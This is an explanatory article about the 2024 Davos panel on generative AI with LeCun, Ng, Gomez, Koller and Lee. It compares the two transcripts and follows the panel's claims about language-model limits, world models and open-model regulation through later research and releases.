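# The Davos 2024 panel on generative AI: LeCun, Ng, Gomez, Koller and Lee

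## The session, its speakers and its two transcripts

"The Expanding Universe of Generative Models" was a 45-minute panel on artificial intelligence at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, on 16 January 2024. Yann LeCun, Kai-Fu Lee, Andrew Ng, Daphne Koller and Aidan Gomez spoke, and Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the American magazine The Atlantic, moderated. Generative models are AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that produce text, images or other material. The speakers discussed how quickly these systems would improve, what they lacked, whether researchers should try to build machines that match people in every respect, and whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use.

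The World Economic Forum brings politicians and company executives to Davos each January. The 2024 meeting ran from 15 to 19 January (Markovitz, 2024, *Davos 2024 Day 4*), and AI was one of its four key themes (World Economic Forum, 2024). Digital Watch's machine-made record of the session, *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024), gives the time as 15:00 to 15:45. Thompson told the audience he had heard that the session sold out in 30 seconds.

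There are two full transcripts of the panel. The World Economic Forum published one, produced by speech-recognition software, with a warning that it may contain errors. Thompson published the other under his own name in *WEF Panel*. The transcripts agree on most of the substance but differ at several points where the wording matters.

### The speakers and their interests

LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. He ran AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The Forum's programme listed him only as a professor at New York University, although the notes to *What's next for generative AI?*, a World Economic Forum podcast from the same meeting, give his post at Meta. The omission matters because Meta had a stake in one of the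 panel's main disputes. It had released its Llama 2 model openly, according to the introduction to LeCun's episode of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, so a law against open release would have affected it directly.

LeCun's criticism of language models conflicted with his employer's product line in January 2024, but it no longer does. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). The new company is developing the kind of system he recommended on the panel, according to *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026).

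Lee was known for his work in speech recognition. At the time of the session he ran 01.AI, a Chinese start-up whose models were climbing the rankings on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Thompson joked on stage about a Chinese model based partly on American work "built by a French guy", evidently meaning Lee's model and LeCun's work. Lee therefore had reason to want Meta's models to stay available. He also acknowledged that a start-up has to put what sells now ahead of research that might make money later.

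Ng was early to train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most of the field now depends on. He founded DeepLearning.AI, which offers AI courses, and ran AI Fund, which starts and finances companies. Both organizations stand to gain when many people can build on cheap models. Koller brought Bayesian methods, which reason with probabilities, into AI, and co-founded the online-course company Coursera with Ng. Her company Insitro applied machine learning to the search for medicines, and on stage she spoke several times about biological data and models that could use it.

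Gomez was 20 when he co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, as the World Economic Forum noted when introducing him on its podcast. The transformer is the network design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. He led Cohere, which sells language models to businesses and so had a commercial reason to keep some of them closed. He was still its chief executive in September 2026, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). That month Cohere announced that it had signed an agreement to combine with the German company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval.

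### The order of discussion

Most of the discussion concerned large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. The models behind chatbots are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predict each from those before it. In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that these models typically have 1 to 500 billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

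Thompson first asked about the pace of progress and whether scaling would keep working. Scaling means improving models by adding computing power, data and size. Lee expected progress to slow a little but remain very fast, and cited MMLU, a test of knowledge on which scores had risen from the 40s and 50s to 90 in two years. Ng thought progress would seem to accelerate because new abilities were arriving alongside scale. These included better computer vision and agents that spend half an hour carrying out one instruction on their own, though he added that the agents did not fully work yet. Gomez said that with twice the computing power he would double the size of his model. Koller objected that Thompson's question had left out data, which she thought had contributed more than anything else to recent progress.

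LeCun used the point about data to argue against LLMs, citing how much a small child sees. He proposed a world model, which learns to predict the next state of the world from its present state and an action, so that a machine can compare actions before taking one. It would predict in representation space, meaning that it would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word. LeCun used the pen in Thompson's hand as an example. Anyone can predict that a dropped pen will fall, but nobody can predict exactly how it will tumble. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* explains his reasoning that a model that tries to predict the whole picture can't predict all the detail and produces a blurry average.

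Koller thought video alone would not be enough, since babies learn cause and effect by intervening in the world. Gomez agreed that autoregressive models would not be enough by themselves. Ng and Lee were more interested in what could be done in the meantime. Ng proposed tools such as a scratchpad for arithmetic, and Lee spoke of "gluing" a search engine to a model to stop it making things up. The panel then argued over AGI and, for most of the remaining time, over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The panel called these models "open source". LeCun wanted foundation models, the large general models that others adapt for particular uses, to be open in this way, and the others supported him with reservations. The panel discussed equality in the last minute and a half.

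### The dispute over AGI as a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Thompson said OpenAI's stated goal was a machine smarter than humans at everything, and asked whether this was the right goal for so many researchers.

LeCun answered by asking, "Should we build airplanes that go faster than birds?" He said people built airplanes to figure out how to fly, and AI research should likewise discover the principles behind intelligence and learning, whether or not they apply to humans. In his view, the best way to discover them is to build intelligent machines. He thought the principles of learning were still largely missing. He said a ten-year-old learns to clear the table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt, and a 17-year-old learns to drive in 20 hours, but no one had reproduced that kind of learning in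 a machine.

Thompson was not satisfied with the analogy, because engineers had become much better at one thing a bird does rather than trying to make a better bird. By that reasoning, researchers should pick particular uses, such as human biology, instead of trying to build a general mind.

Koller raised a different objection, that current AI teaches us about "an intelligence" but perhaps little about our own. She doubted that aeroplanes had taught anyone how birds fly, and said, "I'm not sure that building LLMs has taught us how people reason." LeCun insisted that aeroplanes had taught us how birds fly. He added that thousands of neuroscience papers use convolutional networks, a design for processing images, as a model of the visual cortex, and that these are far better than the template matching that came before. But he conceded that attempts to use LLMs to explain how the brain understands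 stories do not work, and Koller replied that they agreed.

They agreed about LLMs, and their remaining disagreement was small. LeCun's opening statement had called only for principles of intelligence in general, a goal that would still make sense even if aeroplanes had taught us nothing about birds. He tied AI to explaining human brains in his reply to Koller, and he could cite vision, but not language, to support that claim.

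Koller's second argument is a stronger objection to making AGI the field's single goal. She said that people are bad at finding subtle patterns in large amounts of mixed data, and that biology and health are full of such problems. A machine that reasoned as people do would have the same weakness. She therefore wanted computers to work on hard problems in health, agriculture and climate that people will not solve on their own, and proposed this as a second path alongside LeCun's.

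Lee sided "more with Daphne". He said that at 18 he had dreamed of AGI as a way to find out how human cognition works, but the LLM had turned out to be something different. When people invented the automobile, he said, nobody wanted to teach it to walk. They put the engine into trucks and aeroplanes. He compared LeCun to Henry Ford for supplying the engine, and said he was less interested in whether the technology resembled a human brain than in what one could build with it.

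Gomez doubted that AI development had a finish line. Models already play Go better than any person, so a system can be superhuman in one domain and poor in another, and progress runs along a continuum. There may be a point at which models are better than humans at everything, but he called AGI "probably an ill-specified definition" and would be content to fall short of it. But he also wanted a tool "as powerful as possible", which in practice is an ambition in the same direction as LeCun's.

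Ng called AGI a great goal and wanted the field to have many goals, with some people working on AGI, some on climate change and some on the life sciences. He also said that biological and digital intelligence have different strengths. Because the usual definition of AGI compares digital intelligence with biological intelligence, he argued, AGI is very hard to reach even as the systems become very valuable. People still define AGI this way. Kahn reported that at Davos two years later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including the highest creativity.

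At the end of the exchange, LeCun said that scientific progress has an "off ramp" where one can "milk an advance" for practical products, and that many people in the room had to take it. Koller objected to applying the term to making better medicines. LeCun agreed that hers was a perfectly good goal, though a different one, and then needled his colleagues by saying they had to some extent abandoned the science. Ng said he had not. The panelists' positions matched their jobs fairly closely. LeCun, who ran a research laboratory, defended AGI as science, while the four who ran companies talked mostly about useful products.

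### The closing round on equality

Equality had come up before the final round, when Lee argued that if one or a few companies dominate AI, the result is great inequality, which affects students, researchers and hobbyists as well as poorer countries. Thompson countered that he had heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the night before that OpenAI could build a machine that exceeds AGI and give it away to reduce income inequality. Lee replied that everyone would naturally doubt that kind of altruism.

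With 90 seconds left, Thompson said that, by most economists' account, the last technological revolution had made the world less equal, and asked each speaker for one thing that would make AI do the opposite. LeCun said that open release is a big factor in equality generally, but that economic equality depends on fiscal policy, not technology. Ng chose training, because companies often fail to adopt AI when their staff cannot use it. Koller changed Ng's answer to education, particularly in structured thinking, which she wanted schools to teach from the elementary years. Lee wanted global competition. He said AI was the first technological platform to come with its own ideology, values and biases, so different countries, cultures and religions should develop their own models and no single country should dominate. Gomez chose access. He said everyone should be able to contribute to the technology,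 and that it should work in their language and include knowledge of their culture.

Four of the five speakers gave answers closely related to their own businesses. Ng and Koller had both founded teaching companies, a connection Koller herself joked about, Lee's company was a Chinese challenger to American firms, and Gomez sold models. That does not make their answers wrong, but none of the four explained how the gains from AI would reach people who do not own or use it. Only the second half of LeCun's answer, on fiscal policy, addressed the distribution of income, which Thompson had asked about. Radical Ventures, an investor in Cohere, left that half out of its summary of the session and mentioned only LeCun's point about open source.

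### Where the transcripts differ

| Passage | World Economic Forum | Thompson | Likelier reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun on the progress of LLMs | "saturating" | "accelerating" | "saturating" |
| LeCun on learning as a child does, with LLMs | we "can" | we "can" | we "can't" |
| Lee on OpenAI's altruism | everyone will "be about" it | everyone will "doubt" it | "doubt" |
| LeCun on OpenAI's secrecy | "clammed up" | "climbed up" | "clammed up" |
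| Ng on models that run on people's own devices | "AGI" | "Edge AI" | "Edge AI" |
| Who says AGI is not "discrete" | Gomez | Thompson | Gomez |
| Who says "That's true" about the US executive order | Ng | Lee | undecided |

The first difference is the most serious, because a reader with only Thompson's version would think LeCun was endorsing the progress of the technology he spent the session criticising. His next sentence begins "Indeed, we're running out of data", which follows from "saturating" but makes little sense after "accelerating". Digital Watch, whose software worked from the recording, also has him describing saturation. Communications Today's *Davos 2024* (2024) reprints a news report whose writer heard the same word, though the report garbles the phrase as "no question of saturating". PYMNTS's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Slams Quest for Human-Level Intelligence* quotes LeCun using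 the verb elsewhere: "Scaling is saturating."

Both transcripts have LeCun saying "we can do this with LLMs today", where "this" is learning about the world the way a four-year-old does. He must have said or meant "can't", because he next says that the field is missing "some essential science". Agreement between the two transcripts therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy. Thompson's transcript contains errors typical of speech recognition, such as "a wolf from alpha" for the mathematics program Wolfram Alpha.

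The speaker who said "That's true" is harder to identify. Thompson had said that President Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report safety tests to the US government, asked for more than a small open-source company could manage, and that some legislative proposals would concentrate power in a few firms. Someone replied "That's true", and Gomez agreed. Ng and Lee both later spoke against regulation, so either could have said it. Thompson was there and knew the voices, but his transcript also attributes to Thompson himself a sentence from the middle of Gomez's answer on AGI, which makes it less reliable on who said what.

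His version also includes exchanges missing from the Forum's. When he called human-level AI the original goal of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, LeCun added, "Still the goal." Thompson asked whether LeCun would want openness even for a future "Llama 200". When Lee complained that the two largest companies were publishing less than before, LeCun objected, "Well, not Meta." The Forum's text also omits Koller's protest about the "off ramp". The first three exchanges concern Meta, which may well be chance. But someone who reads only the Forum's page, which identifies LeCun throughout as a New York University professor, will see little about Meta, his employer.

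Neither transcript contains any discussion of extinction risk from AI. The closest topic is misuse. Thompson mentioned the fear that open models would help "bad guys", LeCun replied that they would get the technology anyway, and Ng granted that people can use intelligence for nefarious purposes. Thompson also asked how anyone would know whether machines trained on one another's output were corrupting themselves while humans had no idea what was going on. Gomez answered that models need experiments in the real world, which addresses data quality but not human control. LeCun and Ng dismissed extinction risk elsewhere within two weeks of the session, and LeCun did so again in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

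## The limits of language models: LeCun's calculation and the tests since

LeCun's case against language models began with a calculation comparing the text that goes into a model with what a small child sees. He gave it on the panel, on the World Economic Forum's podcast from the same meeting, and in an interview with TIME on 26 January.

### The calculation

LeCun said that the biggest LLMs trained on about 10 trillion tokens, at about two bytes each:

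10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

By his estimate a person would need between 150,000 and 200,000 years to read that much, which is about right for someone who reads eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow of data through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child comes out ahead by a factor of about 58. LeCun rounded the second total to 10¹⁵ and said 50.

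Later models narrow the gap. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) report that Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B, two open-weight models released later in 2024, were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, which lowers the ratio to between 32 and 38. Doubling the larger figure to 36 trillion tokens would lower the ratio to 16.

LeCun's figure for vision is much less certain than his figure for text, and he has since changed it. The Next Web reported that in Paris in July 2026 he put both all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual intake at about 10¹⁴ bytes. Over 16,000 hours, that is 1.7 megabytes per second, less than a tenth of the rate he gave at Davos. The factor of 50 between vision and text has therefore disappeared, more because he lowered his figure for the child than because the amount of text grew.

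Even the original figures wouldn't show how much anyone can learn from the data, because bytes measure only the size of a signal. One frame of video is nearly the same as the next, while people mostly write down what they think is worth telling. Children who are blind from birth get none of this visual data, but they still learn that a dropped cup falls. LeCun said on stage that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, so machines have plenty of video to learn from. He said they lacked a way to learn from it, and counting bytes can't show whether such a way exists.

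TIME's interviewer objected that text holds the whole history of human knowledge, while a four-year-old's eyes supply only basic information about a three-dimensional world. LeCun answered, "The vast majority of human knowledge is not expressed in text." He meant the common sense people learn in their first year, before they can speak. He said LLMs have no access to it and blamed this for their hallucinations (made-up answers).

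This reply is the main argument, and it doesn't depend on the calculation. It is a claim about what text leaves out, and researchers can test it by looking at what models trained largely on text can and cannot do.

### Predicting in representation space

A language model can handle uncertainty because the next token comes from a finite list, and the model can give every entry a probability. Nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. LeCun said he had worked on video prediction for nine years and that predicting pixels had failed. The predicted frames are blurry because training penalises every wrong pixel. If a model has to predict a single picture of Thompson's falling pen, it minimises the expected penalty by blending all the ways the pen might tumble.

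LeCun's alternative uses two networks. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers called a representation, and a predictor uses the current frame's representation to predict the next one. Training compares the prediction with the next frame's actual representation, not with the picture, so the encoder can leave out exactly how the pen tumbles and keep the fact that it falls. LeCun calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It fails if the encoder gives every picture the same numbers, because the predictions are then always correct but contain no information about the pictures. Much of the technical work goes into preventing this collapse.

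A world model adds actions. The idea is much older than the technology: 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and of its own possible actions. A machine with such a model can plan in four steps:

1. It encodes the present scene and the goal.
2. It tries out many sequences of actions inside the model.
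3. It picks the sequence whose predicted result lies closest to the goal.
4. It carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

Once this worked, LeCun told the panel, "nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive LLMs anymore." But on the podcast he said of such systems, "I can't show you an example of it because it doesn't work yet."

### Experiments, teachers and tools

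Koller thought that LLMs captured only associations, not cause and effect. LeCun replied that a world model would capture causality, because it would predict the effects of actions. That answers only part of her objection, because the model would still need a source of data about actions. Koller wanted computers to design their own experiments, from dropping a pen to putting five chemicals into a cell, and to learn from the results. She said the world was too complicated for anyone to build an adequate simulation for them to practise in.

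Gomez complained that models stop learning when companies release them. Training happens beforehand, without contact with people or surroundings, and nothing a user does afterwards changes the model. He also saw a shortage of people who could teach them. Anyone off the street could once improve a model by showing it how to speak properly. By 2024 it took a master's student and then a PhD, "and then who?" he asked. He wanted models to get past this limit by debating and testing ideas among themselves, as long as they could also run experiments in the real world.

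Ng did not think errors in arithmetic showed much about a model's intelligence. An LLM often gets the product of two large numbers wrong when it has to answer at once, but so do people, and they improve a great deal with pencil and paper. He expected a scratchpad and other tools to overcome some of the limits in the short term, with more fundamental changes later. Lee proposed fixes such as a link to Wolfram Alpha for mathematics, and was content to call them patches. He admitted that this wasn't elegant, and said that LLMs gave an "incredible pretence of logical reasoning" but still solved real problems.

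The panelists' forecasts of how fast AI would progress followed from these views. Lee expected a slight slowdown because of diminishing returns from scaling, but saw no plateau. His own company had made its gains by adjusting data and training, not by building larger models. Ng expected progress to feel faster, but conceded that scaling was getting harder. Gomez said progress might accelerate, since the next generation of GPUs would allow larger models and methods that need more compute. LeCun said that autoregressive LLMs were saturating and that the breakthroughs he wanted might take one year or ten. His forecast is compatible with Ng's, because LeCun was talking about autoregressive LLMs and Ng about the whole field.

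### World models since the panel

LeCun's approach got its first substantial test on real robots with a system that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, built at Meta and described in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained a network of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and making the network predict a representation of the missing parts. They then froze this network and trained a smaller predictor on under 62 hours of video of people steering a robot arm by remote control, together with a record of the arm's movements.

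The team tested the resulting model on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by copying demonstrations, and made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
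| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

A second comparison bears directly on LeCun's claim about pixels. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, to plan for the same kind of arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action and succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. There were few trials, and the team was using a rival's model for a job nobody had reported trying before. Still, the fifteenfold difference in speed is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits LeCun's view that a planner shouldn't process detail it doesn't need.

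The system's planning was modest. For pick-and-place tasks, people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, first the object in the gripper and then the object near its destination. It planned only one action ahead in the comparison with Cosmos. The researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. Longer plans are difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

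A million hours of video is more than sixty times the waking hours of the four-year-old in LeCun's calculation, though the clips were short and low-resolution. The system still could not choose an action until it had the 62 hours of robot data. Koller was therefore right that watching is not enough, although the system needed surprisingly little action data. But people chose the actions in that data, and the system designed no experiments of its own.

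LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has since worked on the missing intermediate steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, each predicting farther ahead and in less detail than the one below. The top level plans towards the final goal, and its first predicted state becomes a target for the level below, and so on down to actual movements. A simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze reached the goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, with less computation for planning. The higher levels retained the ant's location but not the position of its legs, much as LeCun had said one should predict that the pen will fall and ignore how it tumbles.

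The gains were uneven. A fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training episodes were too short. The higher levels dropped little detail from the data on handling objects, a skill household robots would need. Zhang and colleagues also used video of real robots, but they only compared plans with the recordings and did not have a robot carry them out.

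Balestriero and LeCun criticize language models more directly. Their paper measures how far a text model and a vision model agree about which items resemble each other. A text JEPA with 109 million parameters agreed with a leading vision model better than any LLM they tested, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was trained on 116 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what the largest LLMs had. They call predicting the next token "a remarkably inefficient route" to a shared picture of the world. This is a weaker criticism than the one LeCun made in 2024. The JEPA and the LLMs all learned from text alone, and the LLMs too came closer to the vision model as they grew. Neither the JEPA's agreement with the vision model nor the LLMs' improvement would be expected if text left out nearly everything about the visible world. The test also doesn't measure what a model can do, and the paper's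 proof doesn't cover the action-driven predictors that LeCun wants for planning.

Work on pixel-based models has also continued. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of high-resolution video that follows a chosen camera path, and according to the company it keeps improving with more computing power. It avoids the blur because a model of this type draws one plausible continuation at random instead of averaging them all. This counts against LeCun's statement that pixel prediction doesn't work, at least for making video, but it doesn't show that such a model is fast or accurate enough for a robot to plan with.

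Others doubt that world models are a route to general intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term has come to stand for everything current AI lacks, and that nobody knows exactly what such a model should contain. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives a 15% chance that a world model beats the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. Its median date for AMI's first public release is May 2028.

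### Language models since the panel

The most important change to LLMs since January 2024 is close to what Ng proposed. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, rewarding the chains that lead to correct results. The scratchpad is in effect now part of the training. Models also learn to use search engines, calculators and program code, so the glue Lee described is now standard.

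On the panel, Ng explained why these models couldn't multiply. AI has since had an enormous effect on mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, which had a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). In November its AI had a computer-checked proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, with a written version of 1,147 pages (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). The same month, a research system that ran on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum conjecture from 2008 by its third day of work (Linford, 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*).

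Mathematics also offers a way round the shortage of teachers Gomez described, because a program that checks proofs doesn't have to be more capable than the model that writes them. His other complaint, that models don't learn continuously, has held up better. Kahn reported that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis still listed continuous learning among the abilities AI lacked, along with learning from a few examples and better long-term memory.

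ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Koller asked for. It puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that when the test launched in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. Astra's gain of about 30 points from the adapted set-up is good evidence for Lee's claim that engineering around the model could cover many of its faults.

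These environments are still far simpler than a kitchen. Mitchell's examples of failure are spatial, such as questions about a map a user uploads. 蒋 also describes a 2024 study in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi routes. The model gave sensible routes but did very badly when it had to make a detour, as though it had not learned the street map.

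Newer language models are better at controlling robot bodies, but they are still unreliable. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This score isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2's results, which came from a real arm and different tasks, but it is evidence against the idea that models of this kind learn nothing useful about the physical world. However, GPT-6.2 Astra still failed 39 times in a simulation where nothing breaks, so the result is compatible with much of LeCun's argument.

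METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Gomez's guess that progress would accelerate has held up best, and Ng's was close to it. The slight slowdown Lee expected did not happen, at least at Anthropic. LeCun may have been right that adding more public text was ceasing to help, since much of the later progress came from other kinds of training. If he meant that LLMs themselves would stop getting much better, he was wrong.

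### Whether these are still the models LeCun meant

LeCun could reply that the systems of 2026 differ from the ones he was criticising. On the panel he described training an LLM as removing the last word of a text and making the network restore it. Today's models are first trained that way, but they then learn from whether their answers were right, take in images as well as text, and receive the results when they run a program or search the web. The reply is limited because the models are still autoregressive, and he said that people would abandon such models, not improve them. In July 2026 he was still making the same criticism of models that take in images, arguing that cutting images into tokens and mixing them with text misses most of what makes the physical world work.

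LeCun wants a system that works out the consequences of an action before taking it. Kahn reported that at Davos in January 2026, LeCun said he couldn't imagine building agents without that ability. The real disagreement is about this ability rather than autoregression, since V-JEPA 2's robot predictor is also autoregressive, predicting each representation from the earlier ones. Whether LLMs do something like this internally remains disputed. They can often manage without it in software, where a failed program produces an error message and the model can try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass.

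In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun said that current AI merely replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He may make these exceptions because a machine can easily check many of its own attempts in both fields. The exception for mathematics is a large concession from someone who told TIME in January 2024 that LLMs "can't really reason", since mathematics is among the purest forms of reasoning.

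Biology may soon be an exception as well. Six weeks after the Seoul remarks, OpenAI reported that 35 of 322 proteins designed with GPT-6.2 had bound to their targets in laboratory tests (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*). A new protein that binds to its target is hard to describe as replayed knowledge. However, the other 287 failed, and laboratory tests were needed to identify them, as Koller would have expected.

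## Open models and regulation: the panel's claims against laws, lobbying and releases

The panelists disagreed about what should replace language models, but all five wanted people to be able to download and adapt some existing ones. They also disagreed about whether companies may keep models closed and how much governments should intervene.

### The five positions

LeCun said that technology everyone treats as a basic common platform ends up open, as the software behind the internet did, because open software is safer and improves faster. He credited AI's progress to researchers who published results and code as soon as they had them. He thought outlawing open models would slow progress while "the bad guys" caught up.

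LeCun's other argument was about culture. He expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and did not want a few companies on the US West Coast to control them. He therefore argued that foundation models had to be open, so that groups elsewhere could adapt them to their own languages and values. Thompson asked whether there was any point at which he would stop releasing models. LeCun did not name one, and instead raised the question of who decides what behaviour is acceptable. Ten days later, TIME asked whether open release would still be right for models approaching human-level intelligence, and he said, "The first-order answer is yes."

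Gomez opposed any ban on open models. He wanted some kinds of model to be open so that independent developers could experiment and challenge the large companies. But he thought a business should have the right to keep its models and data closed to gain a competitive advantage.

Ng agreed with LeCun about the benefits of openness but disagreed about its history. He pointed out that everyone in AI builds on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, whose designs are closed. He thought that societies choose how open their technology is, and that over-regulation was a much greater danger than under-regulation. His chip example seriously weakens LeCun's first argument. Volunteers can write internet software in their spare time, but a leading AI model, like a chip, costs a great deal to develop, so open releases of such models depend on someone being willing to pay for the development.

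Lee valued open models as a check on inequality, and said his company had followed Meta's example. But he thought both open and closed approaches were viable, and that some companies might reasonably keep even a foundation model closed. He was the bluntest of the five about government, saying, "I'm absolutely against regulation." Koller worried that one, two or three companies would design their models for particular uses, and that the next inventor, perhaps one with a new kind of data, would have no suitable model to build on. She wanted a strong foundation of open models but did not think every model had to be open.

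She added that she didn't think LeCun was claiming otherwise. In Thompson's transcript he answers, "No, I agree, I agree." The World Economic Forum's version leaves out this reply, which makes him look more isolated than he was. Meta's policy was much the same. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that week in *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* (2024) that it was sometimes appropriate not to release proprietary models openly. He also said openness was in Meta's own interests.

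### Regulating uses or regulating models

Lee was against regulation, but Gomez and Ng were not. In a Davos interview for a World Economic Forum (2024) podcast on AI governance, Gomez said that better policy and regulation were definitely needed. He wanted each industry's existing regulators to learn about generative AI and deal with its risks in their field. His example was a rule that a doctor must review an AI system's output before it affects a patient. He said that a single law for a technology as general as language might be "a fool's errand". He also doubted that an international regulator would work, although he wanted countries to coordinate.

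He also wanted rules to take account of a company's size. Heavy requirements favour companies with 100-person legal teams, and AI already favours incumbents because it takes so much money to build.

Ng drew a similar line between applications and technology. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter he published two months before Davos, he used a medical device that runs on a foundation model as an example of an application, and the model itself as an example of technology. He argued that governments should regulate the device, because regulating the model would slow down every use of it, including the harmless ones. At a World Economic Forum (2023) meeting in San Francisco the same week, he said that transparency and auditing rules made sense for a company with a billion users, which could afford to comply, but that applying the same rules to a start-up would let large companies "pull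 the ladder up behind themselves".

The distinction works well for hospitals and banks, which regulators already supervise, but badly for someone who downloads a model to write malicious software, because no regulator will see that application. Sara Hooker, who led research at Gomez's company Cohere, raised a related problem at the San Francisco meeting. Her laboratory was about to release a multilingual model, and she said that once the weights (the model's parameters) were out, anyone could copy them and the laboratory would lose track of where people used the model. She considered open models critical to the field but said they amplified risk. Ng replied that transparency reduces risk, and Peter Hallinan of Amazon Web Services said both were true.

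### What the executive order required

Thompson objected that complying with President Biden's order took "massive legal teams". The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the department set other conditions, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

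None of this prohibited anyone from publishing weights. The questions about protecting weights were awkward for an open developer, but it could have answered that it intended to release them.

The reporting had not begun when Thompson spoke. The department sent out its first survey ten days later, according to the rule it proposed that September in the Federal Register (2024). It estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is:

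5,000 hours ÷ 15 ≈ 333 hours each

One person could do that in a little over eight working weeks.

Meta's largest open model of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B, was also below the threshold. Epoch AI, which tracks AI training, estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 38% of the threshold. Among the models with estimates in Epoch's 2025 list, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶, and Epoch called the Claude estimate speculative. Thompson was therefore wrong about the order as it stood, at least for language models. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower and could have applied to much smaller developers, though the department planned to handle those models in a separate survey.

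Ng's better argument was that reporting might lead to other burdens later. Europe's AI Act provides some support for this. It sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and Epoch AI counted 33 models at or above it, including Llama 3.1-405B.

Anna Makanju, who ran global affairs at OpenAI, responded to suspicion about large companies on the same podcast as Gomez. She said that the order's threshold was meant to spare start-ups, and that a company that could spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could also meet some regulatory requirements. She complained that OpenAI would be accused of escaping the consequences if it opposed rules and of keeping out competitors if it supported them.

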